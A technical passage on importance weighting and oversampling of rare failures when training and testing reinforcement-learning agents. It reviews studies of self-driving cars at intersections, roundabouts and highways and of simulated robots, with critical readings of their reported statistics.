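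Without the importance weights, the agent's caution depends on a sampling rate that the trainer may have chosen for other reasons. Someone who raises the hazard's frequency from 20% to 40% to reduce noise would double its implied penalty to 8,000, perhaps without noticing. It seems better to keep the weights and set the penalty or α explicitly.

### Do weights still work in large networks?

Byrd and Lipton (2018) raised a different objection in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the network predicted the heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs. Networks trained with different weights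 agreed with each other 82% of the time, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points (78%).

They also removed most of the images of one animal and reduced the other's weight to compensate. The network still favoured the animal with more images. This is the worrying result for someone who oversamples hazards, because the sampling changed what the network learned and the weights did not undo it.

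This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it never has to trade one example off against another. It keeps reducing its error by becoming more confident. For an example classified correctly with a large margin m, the usual cross-entropy error is about e^−m. A weight of 20 turns this into 20 · e^−m ≈ e^−(m − 3), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 3. As training continues, the margins grow without limit and a difference of 3 stops mattering. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of this effect.

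Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, therefore attribute the problem to the error function, not the size of the network. If the error shrinks like 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 20 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 20, however large the margin becomes. In their neural network experiments, weights worked better with this kind of error, improving test accuracy by as much as 9%. Their theory also suggests that the weights should be much larger than the usual ratios, roughly their cubes.

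Changing the error function does not generally solve this problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for squared error, which is closer to what reinforcement learning uses to estimate values. If a very wide network fits every training example, it ends up close to the unweighted solution, even if the example weights change during training. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit noticeably worse. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the example weights' effect, but *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) found no benefit when the training classes were unbalanced.

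Weights matter before training reaches that point. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only around step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Many networks never train long enough to lose the effect. Byrd and Lipton saw it fade in a language model only after more than 100 passes through the data, and people usually fine-tune that model for three or four. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

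These results all concern fixed sets of labelled examples, whereas in a simulator the same observation can lead to different outcomes. In the two-road example with a hidden hazard, the outcome is sometimes 10 and sometimes −190. No network can predict both from the same observation, so it learns an average that depends on the weights. Vo's experiments show a simple version of this effect. A straight-line classifier that could not separate two crescent-shaped groups kept favouring whichever group had the larger weight, while a small neural network that could separate them learned the same boundary whatever the weights.

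If the hazard is visible, the network can fit both outcomes and the weights may lose their effect, but the best policy doesn't depend on them in that case. So the weights should keep their effect where an agent needs them, provided it keeps training on fresh episodes. An agent that trains repeatedly on stored episodes, as with the replay buffers covered later, could memorise individual outcomes instead. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their images the wrong label, the network memorised these too, and the weights still had no effect.

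### Four ways to train a car for an intersection

*Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (Arief, Timmerman and colleagues, 2024) compares training with and without weights in simulated traffic. The agent drives one car through a T-intersection or a roundabout among other simulated cars. Each episode ends in success, a crash, or a timeout if the car takes too long.

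Each of the other drivers maximises r₁ + β · r₂, where r₁ rewards getting through without a collision, r₂ rewards high speed, and the number β sets the driver's behaviour. Arief and colleagues treat low values of β as aggressive, although a higher β gives speed more weight. They first trained separate drivers for nine values of β from −1 to 3, then one network that can imitate a driver with any β in between. *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and used such a varied population of drivers to make a car's policy more robust.

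The agent sees how the other cars move but not their β, so it must often act before it can tell what kind of driver is coming. It trained under four schemes:

- **Uniform, uncorrected:** β is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 3, and there are no weights.
- **Uniform, corrected:** β has the same distribution, and the importance weight p(β)/q(β) multiplies the reward.
- **Naturalistic:** β follows the nominal distribution.
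- **Cross-entropy, corrected:** β follows a proposal aimed at the agent's failures, again with weights.

The last three schemes all maximize the average return under p, so with enough training they should lead to equally good policies. Any gap between them comes from noise or slow learning. Comparing the two uniform schemes tests correction directly, because they draw the same drivers and differ only in the weights.

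### The synthetic test

In the first experiment, the nominal β was normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Arief and colleagues set the proposal to a normal distribution with mean 0.5 instead of iterating the cross-entropy method. The lower mean makes drivers much more aggressive than usual. They tested each policy in 5,000 runs and weighted the results to match the nominal traffic.

| Training scheme | Success | Crash | Timeout |
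|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, uncorrected | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Uniform, corrected | 88% | 11% | 10% |
| Naturalistic | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| Cross-entropy, corrected | 81% | 11% | 8% |

The second row adds up to 109%, probably because its 10% timeout rate is a misprint for 1%. That rate's reported standard deviation, 0.13, would fit a rate of 1% or 2% but not 10%.

Correction cut the crash rate of uniform training from 33% to 11%. The uncorrected agent hardly ever timed out and crashed three times as often as the others. This was unexpected, because the two-road example suggests that an agent trained on too many dangerous drivers should become timid. Perhaps waiting did little to prevent crashes with the most aggressive drivers, so the agent learned to cross quickly whoever was coming. The uniform distribution also contains too many very gentle drivers, who might have taught the agent that other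 cars give way.

The cross-entropy proposal did worse than the corrected uniform one, probably because its weights vary much more. Half of the nominal drivers have a β above 1.5, but the proposal produces such drivers in only 2.3% of episodes, so those few episodes account for half of the total weight. The average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, compared with 2.3 for the uniform proposal. A thousand episodes therefore have an effective sample size of about 18 with the cross-entropy proposal and 440 with the uniform one.

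### Intersections and roundabouts

For the second experiment, Arief and colleagues estimated the nominal distribution from drone recordings of traffic at two T-intersections in Aachen and two roundabouts in the same area. They found the β that best explains each recorded car's path and smoothed these values into a distribution. Drivers at one intersection were noticeably more aggressive than those at the other, so weights computed for one junction would be wrong for another.

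This time they ran the cross-entropy method repeatedly. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the agent on the current proposal, with weights.
2. Use the cross-entropy method to fit a normal distribution to the values of β behind the worst 10% of episodes, adjusting only its mean and keeping the standard deviation at 0.5.
3. Estimate the agent's failure rate from the resulting distribution, with weights.
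4. Make the next training proposal an equal mixture of all the normal distributions found so far.

| Training scheme | Intersection: success | Crash | Timeout | Roundabout: success | Crash | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, uncorrected | 75% | 23% | 1% | 79% | 15% | 5% |
| Uniform, corrected | 85% | 13% | 2% | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Naturalistic | 82% | 8% | 10% | 80% | 3% | 16% |
| Cross-entropy, round 1 | 83% | 11% | 6% | 73% | 15% | 12% |
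| Cross-entropy, round 2 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Cross-entropy, round 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% | 82% | 8% | 8% |

Correction helped uniform training at intersections, where success rose from 75% to 85%, but not at roundabouts, where it fell from 79% to 75% and crashes became more common. The cross-entropy scheme had the highest success rate in both places by round 3. At roundabouts, though, its lead over naturalistic training was only two points and came from fewer timeouts, and its agent crashed more than twice as often (8% against 3%). Naturalistic training, which draws traffic at its natural frequencies, would have been the best choice there for a trainer who cares mainly about crashes.

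Arief and colleagues give wide spreads for these figures, such as 75% ± 44% and 85% ± 38% for the two uniform schemes at intersections. These are almost exactly the spreads that any yes-or-no outcome produces. A test that succeeds 75% of the time has a standard deviation of 43%, however many times it is repeated. The spreads are therefore weak evidence of whether a second training run would give the same ranking. The paper cites the cross-entropy policy's smaller spread as a sign of consistency, but any policy with a higher success rate would have a smaller spread.

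The roundabout spreads are smaller than this and may measure differences between the ten repetitions of each experiment. If so, the fall from 79% to 75% has a standard error of about 12 points, so it can't be distinguished from no change. The cross-entropy scheme's two-point lead over naturalistic training is just as uncertain.

At intersections, the proposal's mean β was −0.12 in the first round, 2.14 in the second and 0.81 in the third. After the agent had trained on aggressive drivers, its worst episodes involved gentle drivers, and then drivers in between. At roundabouts, the means were 2.55, −0.24 and 0.97. The proposal followed the agent's weaknesses, as CeSoR's did in the maze, and the mixture kept the earlier regions of β in training.

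But an equal mixture of the three intersection distributions is nearly flat. Its density stays between 0.20 and 0.35 from β = −0.5 to β = 2.4, compared with 0.25 for the uniform distribution from −1 to 3. By the third round, the cross-entropy scheme therefore drew much the same drivers as the corrected uniform scheme and gave them similar weights. Its success rate was still eight points higher at intersections and seven at roundabouts. The final proposal alone probably doesn't explain this gap. It may come from the order in which the agent met the drivers, from extra training if each round continued from the last policy, or from the filter described below.

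The paper also reports success rates of 98% at intersections and 94% at roundabouts by round 10, but these figures are partly projected. The measured results in the table stop at round 3, with 93% at intersections and 82% at roundabouts, and a chart combines actual and projected performance for the later rounds. The roundabout figure is more doubtful because it assumes another 12 points of improvement.

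Even the best of these policies crashed in about one crossing out of 33, so crashes were not rare. An ordinary batch of 400 episodes would contain at least 12 of them on average. The experiment compares ways of reweighting common failures, so it can't show how well the same scheme would work for a crash that occurs once in 10,000 crossings.

### Crashes that no policy can avoid

Arief and colleagues expect success to level off at about 98% at intersections and 94% at roundabouts because some crashes are unavoidable. They show two examples from the proposal, a car that suddenly accelerates into the agent's path and a scene too crowded to get through. That would make the remaining 2% and 6% of episodes impossible. Real roundabouts are far less dangerous than that, so some of these failures probably come from the simulated drivers, or from limits of the agent that more training would not fix.

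Unavoidable crashes are a particular problem for the cross-entropy method. The method shifts the proposal distribution toward the worst 10% of episodes, and an episode that nobody can survive stays among the worst however well the agent drives. As the agent learns to handle everything else, the proposal tends to concentrate on the impossible cases.

In the two-road example, this would be a hazard that subtracts 200 points on both roads. The short road would still be ahead by the same two points, so the agent would learn nothing from the hazard. At a frequency of 20%, the hazard would also add noise with a standard deviation of 80 points to every comparison between the roads.

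In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) define a scenario as solvable if at least one policy can reach a minimum level of safety in it. No one can check every policy, so they test scenarios with a rule-based expert that knows the other cars' future positions. They start with a generator that turns recorded traffic into attacks by making another car swerve or cut in. They have the expert drive through candidate attacks and fine-tune the generator to prefer those the expert can survive.

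This reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The attacks stayed about as close, with the average minimum time to collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds. An expert that knows the future can escape situations that no ordinary driver could, so some of the remaining scenarios may be impossible for the agent.

They then trained cars on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others, both as recorded and with attacks:

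| Training scenes | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| With unfiltered attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| With solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen for the agent's weaknesses | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Filtering made a small difference, about the size of the variation between training runs (1 to 3 points), unsurprisingly, since only 4% of the original attacks were unsolvable. The improvement in the last row comes from a model that predicts whether the current policy would survive each scene and picks scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. Without a filter, this sampler would choose unsolvable scenes more often than any others, since their predicted chance of failure never falls.

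None of these schemes uses importance weights, yet the cars that trained on attacks also crashed less in normal traffic and completed more of their routes. The rule Jiang and colleagues derived may explain why. A car that swerves toward the agent is usually visible, so the agent can learn to react to it without driving timidly the rest of the time.

Arief and colleagues use a simpler filter. They drop scenarios in which the agent still fails after a few rounds of training, and adjust the mixture to explore other values of β. This filter can't distinguish an impossible scenario from one that takes a long time to learn. It can also remove scenarios that teach the agent something useful. For example, a crowded intersection may be impossible to cross safely but easy to survive by waiting, and an agent that never trains on it again has less reason to learn to wait. Dropping scenarios is harmless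 only if every action in them leads to the same result.

### One number for every hazard

The experiment varies only β, so no proposal can make a distracted driver or a wet road more common. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that one parameter may not capture how several drivers interact, and that other kinds of road users or changing weather would need richer models.

A single parameter also leaves little need for a fitted proposal. The uniform distribution covers the range from −1 to 3 well enough that 1,000 weighted episodes in the synthetic test are equivalent to about 440 ordinary ones. If ten independent parameters each had this nominal distribution and a uniform proposal over the same range, the average squared weight would be 2.26¹⁰, or about 3,400. A thousand episodes would then be equivalent to less than one ordinary episode, and a fitted proposal would be essential. But Arief and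 colleagues expect the cross-entropy search to need more computation and the mixture to become harder to fit as parameters are added. The experiment therefore tests the method where uniform sampling is a strong competitor, not in the larger problems where the method would matter most.

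## Self-driving cars trained on simulated crashes and near misses

In the intersection experiments, a single number described the other drivers, and even the best policy crashed about once in 33 crossings. Highway traffic is a harder problem because every nearby car makes a new choice several times a second, and a crash may require two or three of those choices in a particular order. Crashes are also much rarer, and a competent self-driving car might have one in several million short drives. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University worked on this problem, first to test self-driving cars and later to train them.

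### The curse of rarity

Engineers often call the shortage of dangerous examples the "long tail" of driving. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the problem comes from the rarity of critical events combined with the huge number of variables in a driving scene, such as the weather, the road layout and the habits of each road user, and not from the shape of the distribution. Nearly all the data an engineer can collect therefore carry almost no information about critical events.

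They define the rarity of the critical set B as r = −log₁₀ P(B), where P(B) is the probability that a training sample belongs to B, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. They prove that, under two conditions explained below, the ordinary estimate of the gradient has at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical samples. They describe this as exponential growth, but r is a logarithm, so a hazard that is ten times rarer makes this minimum ratio only ten times larger.

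The same problem affects a car's object recognition. Liu and Feng write that methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to one, while the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one.

As with the four-legged robot, engineers have fewer failures to learn from as a self-driving car gets safer. In 2024, Liu and Feng still described a significant gap in the safety of self-driving cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

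Liu and Feng propose making better use of rare-event data, building models that generalise from less of it (people learn to drive in under a hundred hours), and designing cars that get into fewer dangerous situations. Dense reinforcement learning is an example of the first remedy.

### Traffic that learns when to misbehave

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues set out to measure a self-driving car's crash rate without driving it hundreds of millions of miles (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Their method trains a neural network that controls the traffic around the car, while the car itself does not learn.

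The nominal distribution comes from models of human driving built from large recordings of real traffic. Every tenth of a second, each background car draws one of 33 manoeuvres: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared.

There is a formula for the ideal way to bias one of these draws, which Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, state for the same kind of test. Let C(s, a) be the probability that the tested car crashes after manoeuvre a in state s, and let C(s) be the average of this over the nominal manoeuvres. Then

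q(a | s) = p(a | s) · C(s, a) / C(s)

Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in with probability 0.001. A cut-in leads to a crash 10% of the time, and any other manoeuvre leads to one 0.001% of the time. The crash probability C(s) is then 0.00011. The ideal proposal, which is the zero-variance proposal applied one step at a time, makes the driver cut in 91% of the time and gives each cut-in a weight of 0.0011.

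If the choice of manoeuvre doesn't affect the chance of a crash, C(s, a) equals C(s) and the formula returns the nominal distribution. Feng and colleagues call such states uncritical. Traffic behaves naturally in these states and each step has a weight of exactly 1, so the episode's weight is a product over a handful of critical steps instead of thousands. This avoids most of the growth of weights over long episodes.

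Because C(s, a) is not known exactly, Feng and colleagues use a criticality measure, a deliberately high estimate of the tested car's chance of crashing within the next second. They use it to identify the critical moments, the most dangerous background car and the manoeuvre that car should attempt. The neural network then sets only the probability that the chosen car carries out that manoeuvre. Everything else follows the nominal distribution.

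### Why dropping uncritical steps shrinks the variance

The network that controls the traffic is hard to train, as is usual with rare rewards, because it receives a reward only when the tested car crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical steps from the data, join each critical step directly to the next, and train the network only on what remains.

To see why the deletion is harmless on average, take the contribution of one step to the policy gradient,

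Y = G · g

where G is the estimated return after the chosen action and g is the direction that makes this action more likely. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, g is zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. In an uncritical state the action does not affect the expected return, so the average of Y is some constant times zero.

Single samples of Y are not zero, however. If a crash earns a reward of 20, every step before it gets credit, including a gentle acceleration by a car 100 metres away half a minute earlier. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, seven of them critical, and each g has a size of about 1 and a random direction. The 1,000 contributions add up to noise with a standard deviation of 20 × √1000, about 630. Using only the seven critical steps reduces it to 20 × √7, about 53.

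Liu and Feng's theorem has two conditions: uncritical steps must contribute nothing on average, and the size of a step's gradient must not depend on whether the step is critical. If the first condition holds, deleting the uncritical steps lowers the variance by exactly the average of Y² over those steps, multiplied by their share of all steps. If Y² is also about as large in critical steps as in uncritical ones, the remaining variance is at most the original variance multiplied by the share of critical steps. The second condition holds roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later, critical steps should have larger gradients than the rest, and the variance will fall by less than the theorem predicts.

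Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a task where a network steered the eight cars nearest to the tested car and received a reward of 20 for each crash. The editing removed 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps, which by the theorem cuts the variance by about 99.3%, as much as a batch 140 times larger would. The learning algorithm learned to cause crashes with the edited data but made no progress with all the data left in.

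Joining the critical steps also helps, because temporal-difference learning passes credit back one step at a time. In one crash the network found, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 28 uncritical steps later another car changed lanes into the tested car. If credit shrinks by 5% per step, only 24% of it reaches the cut-in. With the uncritical steps removed, the cut-in is only one step away.

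Deleting uncritical steps reduces noise but not the amount of simulation, because the simulator still has to run those steps to reach the critical ones. Each training iteration used 60,000 retained steps, and on the simplest highway the method skipped 99.78% of steps, so an iteration needed roughly 27 million simulated steps, or about a month of driving. Deleting steps also leaves the average gradient unchanged for whatever distribution the trainer samples from, so importance weights are still needed when that distribution differs from the target.

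### Crashes that the proposal could hide

The network's goal is a proposal that gives the least noisy estimate of the crash rate. Feng and colleagues derive its reward directly from the variance. For an episode x it is

−(1 if the tested car crashes, otherwise 0) · p(x)/q(x) · p(x)/q_b(x)

Here q is the proposal the network is learning, and q_b is the distribution that produced the training episodes. The reward averaged over q_b equals minus the average squared weight of crashes under q, so maximising the reward minimises the variance, by the same argument as in OFFER.

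If q generates its own training episodes, any kind of crash it stops producing disappears from the data. The network is then not penalized for missing those crashes, and the estimated variance is too low because the crashes that would raise it most are absent. In the experiments, a network trained this way caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. The same problem arises with the robot that falls two ways, except that here the training itself pushes the network to neglect one kind of failure.

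They therefore keep q_b fixed throughout. At critical moments the chosen car attempts the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise draws from its remaining nominal manoeuvres. They prove that the best q_b would do nearly the opposite of the current q, sampling most where q samples too little. Since this ideal is unattainable, the fixed 1% is a workable compromise. Values of 5% and 10% worked about equally well.

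### The speed-up, and what it measured

Feng and colleagues counted how many test drives it takes to know the crash rate to within 30% either way, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Drives in natural traffic | Drives in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
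| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, 4 km highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every ten million natural drives and in 3.2 of every thousand drives in the trained traffic. Making crashes 20,000 times as common could have cut the number of test drives needed by a factor of 20,000. The actual factor was about 2,000 because the weights of the crashes vary so much that an accurate estimate needs about 290 weighted crashes, compared with 30 natural ones.

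The weighted crash rate matched the natural one, and so did the weighted breakdown of crashes by type and severity. The 3.15 million drives in trained traffic contained about 10,000 crashes, but the 234 million natural drives used for comparison contained only about 37. With so few crashes to divide among the categories, the evidence for the match in type and severity is weaker.

In the track tests, a real Lincoln sedan drove around an empty track while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The simulator sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio and received the Lincoln's position back, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The tests therefore examined the car's decisions, not its ability to see. The speed-ups above 100,000 come from simplified models of human drivers. With the more realistic models, Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for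 a university group. The speed-up for realistic traffic is closer to a thousand.

All of this tests an existing car. The method produced both crashes and near misses, with weights that restore their true frequencies. Feng and colleagues suggested that these could speed up the training of cars, but left that for future study.

### What the tester must know about the car

The criticality measure relies on a prediction of how the tested car will react, usually made with a simpler driving model called a surrogate. Yang and colleagues examined an earlier version of the method and found cases where the surrogate handled a situation safely but the tested car did not. The traffic then rarely creates that situation, so the estimated crash rate may be too low.

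As with the robot's falls to the left, the estimate stays unbiased in principle, but 91,000 drives will almost never contain such a crash. If one occurred on the two-lane highway, its weight would be near 1, compared with about 0.00005 for the average crash, and the estimate would be about 70 times too high.

Yang and colleagues mix the proposals from several surrogates and adjust the mixture as test results come in. A learning algorithm estimates the tested car's crash probabilities, concentrating on the states where the car differs most from the surrogates, and the mixture gives more weight to the surrogates that predict those probabilities best. In simulated overtaking, this method needed fewer tests than testing in natural traffic or with a single surrogate. It still misses hazards that every surrogate handles well.

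The tester must also choose what can vary. Feng and colleagues varied the moving cars and the shape of the road, but not the weather, roadworks or the reliability of digital maps.

### Training the car, and why near misses matter

*Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) moved from testing self-driving cars to training them. A network trained only to cause crashes can ignore most of a drive, but a car must also arrive on time and ride comfortably. Its uneventful steps therefore affect its return, and deleting them all would leave it no data on ordinary driving.

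The main finding in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* is that training on crashes and near misses together works better than training on crashes alone. Henry Liu, who leads the Mcity test facility, said that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and that they show the car getting out of trouble.

The theory behind dense learning supports keeping near misses in the training data. Suppose a car cuts in, and braking at once leads to a near miss while anything else causes a crash. A crash has a return of −100, a near miss has a return of 0, and the policy brakes with probability b. The average return is −100(1 − b), so a near miss is 100(1 − b) better than average and a crash is 100b worse. If a single parameter controls how strongly the policy favours braking, near misses supply a share 1 − b of the average update and crashes supply the rest. A car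 that brakes only 20% of the time therefore gets 80% of its update from near misses. Data is safe to delete when its average contribution to the update is zero, and near misses don't meet that condition.

For a car that already brakes 99% of the time, the share falls to 1%, so in this simple case near misses matter most for hazards the car has not yet learned to handle. They are still useful in another way, because each one marks a state where a slightly different action would have caused a crash, and such states are a thousand times easier to find than crashes.

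Training only on crashes also stops the agent from learning. Every episode ends equally badly, and the learned value estimate soon predicts this exactly. No action then looks better or worse than expected, so the update vanishes, as it did on the plateau in the guarded maze. Adding near misses lets the agent compare actions that lead to a crash with actions that avoid one.

Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in the car's safety performance in tests at Mcity. CCAT's *Self-driving cars*, a summary from the Michigan transport centre that helped fund the work, gives the same figure and adds that the method generates near-miss situations in simulation and gives them priority. Neither account gives the car's initial performance or the measure used. Without these, the figure is hard to interpret, because a tenfold fall in crashes would be routine for a car that crashed on one drive in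 ten but remarkable for one that crashed on one drive in ten million.

### The seesaw problem

Liu describes a "seesaw problem" that arises when engineers fix a car one failure at a time. They find a weakness, simulate many variations of it and train the car until it goes away. Later, another aspect of the same weakness appears, or one the car never had before.

The agent at the simulated intersections failed with gentle drivers after training on aggressive ones. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that makes a car brake harder when another driver cuts in also changes how it responds when another driver drifts within their lane. A proposal distribution that concentrates on the latest weakness also takes samples away from everything else, including old weaknesses the network is forgetting how to handle.

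Liu sees two possible solutions, redesigning the network or changing the training data, and considers the first too slow and expensive. Adding near misses to the training data also helps here, because they come from many situations that the car currently survives but could stop surviving.

### Dangerous scenes rebuilt from driving logs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, start from recordings of real driving instead of a model of human drivers. They work with end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path. Their method has four stages:

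1. Train a base model to imitate human drivers, then run it through every recorded scene while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. Keep the scenes where it collides or leaves the road.
2. Rebuild each of these scenes as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Software can render the cloud from any viewpoint, so the car sees realistic images even when it leaves the recorded path.
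3. Use a generative model of traffic to vary how the other road users behave, for example by steering one of them into a cut-in.
4. Continue training the base model by reinforcement learning on these scenes.

Nothing in the last stage corrects for frequency. The training distribution is a plain mixture,

(1 − α) · real logs + α · simulated scenes

and from the simulated scenes the trainer keeps mostly the moments of failure or near failure. There are no importance weights, so this is uncorrected oversampling. Weights would be hard to compute in any case, since nobody knows how often real drivers would produce a particular generated cut-in.

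The real logs and a penalty also limit how much the policy changes. The logs keep ordinary driving in the mixture, and the penalty grows as the policy's choices move away from those of the base model. In the version for a commercial system, training combined one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones, so α was about 17%.

The public experiments used nuPlan, an open collection of driving logs. About 52,000 training scenes yielded 5,340 failures, which means that the base model failed in roughly one scene in ten. Li and colleagues then tested several kinds of further training on 288 difficult scenes from a separate set. Each lasted four seconds, and the car succeeded if it neither collided nor left the road. They also scored how far it got along its route, and how well it planned in common scenes:

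| Further training on | Success, difficult scenes | Progress, difficult scenes | Score, common scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Common logs | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Difficult logs | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Replays of synthetic difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Interactive difficult scenes, without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 | 88.5 |
| Interactive difficult scenes, with the traffic model | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

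The rise in success rate from 73.7% to 88.9% means about 44 fewer failures in 288 scenes, well beyond chance. Further training on logs alone did not raise it, so the improvement isn't simply an effect of retesting the model on scenes it found hard.

The car trained on synthetic replays failed almost as rarely as the best one, but it covered 30% less of its route than the base model and planned worse in common scenes. Judged by success rate alone, it would have looked almost completely fixed.

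The full method avoided this, with progress slightly above the base model's. But adding the traffic model raised success by 11 points and lowered progress by nine, so the more dangerous traffic apparently made the car more cautious. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common such traffic is, so training without weights can't determine it. Leaving out the weights does the least harm when hazards are visible, as most of these are, and the better score in common scenes suggests that the extra caution was mostly limited to scenes that needed it.

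Li and colleagues also estimate that matching the gain with ordinary data alone would take about 14 times as much data, but they extrapolate this from a trend measured only up to about 103,000 scenes. The advantage they measured directly is smaller. A model trained on 50,000 scenes and then trained further beat a base model trained on twice the data.

### Huawei's driving system

Li and colleagues also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs in more than a million cars. Its base model had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's simulator, collisions with cars that cut in fell by 45.5% over 643 difficult cases. Over 1,206 other difficult cases, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1% and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. In nearly 11,000 common cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%.

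These are relative changes, so their reliability depends on the number of collisions. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 220 to 120 are both 45.5% reductions, but the first could easily be partly due to luck. Every category changed in the same direction, including the common cases, which is better evidence than any single percentage.

The road test adds little evidence that the new model is safer. The new model drove 200 kilometres around Shanghai without a safety driver stepping in, while the base model needed one intervention after failing to react to a cut-in. If the base model needs help once per 200 kilometres on average, it would still finish that distance without help 37% of the time.

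Li and colleagues ran only one round of the method, except in a test on the smaller public model, where several rounds tended to destabilise the policy. They attribute this to the network being too small to learn new corrections without disrupting old skills. Fitted proposals, such as those from the cross-entropy method, depend on repeated rounds, so this instability is an obstacle to tracking the car's weaknesses as they change. The Huawei model is larger, but they have not shown that it stays stable beyond one round.

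The method also finds only the kinds of failure already in the logs. A road layout or manoeuvre that no car in the fleet has recorded will not appear in the first stage, however the later stages vary the scene. The rebuilt images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, such as when it swerves. The traffic model is least reliable for pedestrians, cyclists and others who don't keep to lanes.

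Driving logs are also skewed because nearly all of them come from drives that ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias and reports that models that learn to predict traffic from such data fail systematically in dangerous situations. For example, a driver generated by such a model might always leave just enough room when cutting in, because every driver in the data did. A car trained against such drivers could learn to rely on that gap.

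## Robots trained where a learned model predicts failure

The traffic researchers identified the dangerous moments of a drive with a criticality measure built from models of how cars and drivers behave. Nobody has a comparable model for an arm that stacks cubes or a four-legged robot that steps into a dip. The trainer can still run the robot many times, record which runs failed, and train a neural network to predict failure from the conditions. The trainer can then use the network to choose the conditions for later runs. But a good robot seldom fails, so the network has few failures to learn from.

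### Failures borrowed from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used failures from earlier in training because the trained agents rarely failed. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more episodes than the whole training run to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and the training log contained those falls.

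They trained a network on the last 200,000 episodes of the log to predict the probability of a fall, f, from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To search for a failure of the final agent, they drew 10,000 poses from the nominal distribution, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest f, and repeated this until it fell. The median agent fell after 33 runs instead of 110,000. The search took about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the network, instead of 77 hours. In a driving game, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall, the search took 5 runs instead of 1,000.

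The cross-entropy method would not have worked here, because it needs a severity score and they recorded only whether the agent failed.

An alternative that takes less computation is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs, and for one of the five agents, none of the old conditions still caused a fall.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

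They also used the network to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. The same pose can lead to a fall in one run and not in the next, since the simulator and the agent both add randomness that the tester can't control. In that case the proposal with the least variance is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)

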